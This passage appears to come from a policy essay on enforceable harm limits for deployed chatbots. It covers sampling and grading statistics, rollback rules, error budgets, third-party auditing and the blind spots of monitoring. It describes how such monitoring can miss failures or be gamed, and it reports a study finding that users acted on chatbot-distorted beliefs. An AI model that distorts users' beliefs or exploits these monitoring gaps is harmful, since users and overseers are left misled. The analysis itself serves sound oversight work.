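On a service with a billion conversations a day, a failure rate that doubles from one to two in 100,000 causes 10,000 extra failures a day, or about 140,000 if the developer takes two weeks to detect the change. If the rate instead doubles from one to two in ten million, the developer would have to grade ten million conversations a day to detect the change in two weeks.

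Grading mistakes also slow the alarm. If the grader wrongly flags ten conversations in every 100,000, the expected number of flagged conversations rises only from 11 to 12 when the true failure rate doubles. The developer would then need about nine times as many conversations to gather the same evidence. The test also assumes failures are independent. At Pinterest, day-to-day changes in prevalence are often due more to grading and shifts in popular topics than to sampling error, so its engineers check their alarm levels against past data.

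To make the limit enforceable, a specification has to say what follows an alarm. For example:

The developer grades 100,000 randomly chosen conversations a day and updates the score. If the score reaches 1,000, the developer has 24 hours to review the failures found. The developer must then restore the previous version of the system or switch off the affected feature, unless the review shows that the score reached 1,000 because of grading errors.

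Without the deadline, a review can become a reason to wait. When an alarm goes off at Pinterest, the system grades the same sample again, and experts examine the violations that affected the estimate most. Pinterest has reason to doubt sudden rises, since false positives tend to raise the measured rate of a rare violation.

Restoring the previous version (rollback) works best when an update caused the problem. If users have found a new way around the safeguards, the previous version may be just as vulnerable, and the developer may have to block the method or restrict access.

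### Error budgets in software operations

Software companies already use a similar arrangement to limit service failures. A team that promises to keep a website working 99.9% of the time has an error budget of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. The team can release new features until the budget runs out, then it stops most releases and works on reliability. Many teams also set an alarm for when they are using the budget too quickly, such as 2% of it in one hour, which is 14.4 times the pace that would make it last 30 days.

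The example specification allows about 9,100 failures a quarter, or 100 a day. The faulty update described at the start, with 4,000 failures in one day, would use 40 times the daily allowance and 44% of the quarterly one. If a website failed like this, an alarm would go off within the hour, because its servers record every failed request automatically. A chatbot developer has to look for harmful answers by grading conversations. If it graded 100,000 of that day's billion conversations, it would have a 67% chance of finding none of the 4,000 failures.

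Error budgets also encourage teams to take more risks when they have budget left. That makes sense for downtime, since a site that never fails is probably updating too slowly. It is harder to defend when the budget is measured in people harmed by the system. Because only detected failures use up the budget, a team that wants to launch something also has a reason not to look too hard for failures.

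### Who can check the figures

Outsiders generally cannot see the conversations behind a company's figures, and replaying public ones, as Sheahan and Carroll did, gives only a rough check.

Social media companies have faced the same demand for outside scrutiny. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three companies that published prevalence figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap, which runs Snapchat. EU law now requires large platforms to assess the risks they create. KGI's *Measuring Risk II* (2026), a Georgetown University study of those assessments, notes that Snap measured the prevalence of self-harm content in 2023 and 2025. The public version of Snap's report leaves out the results.

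Snap wrote in its EU assessment that minors were not its main users, but according to court documents from US lawsuits, people aged 13 to 17 accounted for nearly half of all time spent on Snapchat. KGI cautions that much of the American evidence may not apply to Europe. Snap's head of user research also testified that the research team had never studied users' mental health, a gap that an auditor would have missed by checking only the company's existing figures.

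AI companies began giving some outsiders more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

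Assessors with access to live traffic could check a published rate using a random sample of conversations instead of reading millions. They would need to confirm that the sample was drawn from all the use the specification covers. They could also choose the random numbers that select the sample, so that the company could not keep drawing samples until it got a low rate. To test the grader, they could secretly add 300 known failures to the conversations it receives. If it caught all 300, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of failures of that kind. This would not test whether the grader recognizes kinds of failure that nobody had thought to add.

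### Use and harm that monitoring misses

Some conversations are unavailable to the developer because a company runs the model on its own servers or has a contract that stops the developer from keeping its data. The Claude.ai study covered only consumer accounts, and it also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so it cannot be used to estimate misuse.

Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor. The developer cannot see the failures or the total number of conversations, so it cannot calculate a rate. Users may have removed the safeguards, and the developer cannot roll the model back if it discovers a problem. A limit on harm therefore has to be based almost entirely on evidence gathered before release.

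Even complete access to the conversations would not show everything that happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that distorted beliefs or decisions had affected what people did, such as regret over sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations (95% interval 0.016% to 0.021%) and of people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% (0.045% to 0.052%). They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

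The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person who became more dependent over several months. It could not compare that person with someone similar who had never used a chatbot, as measuring uplift requires. Researchers would need to follow people over time, with their consent, and ask what happened to them outside the chat.
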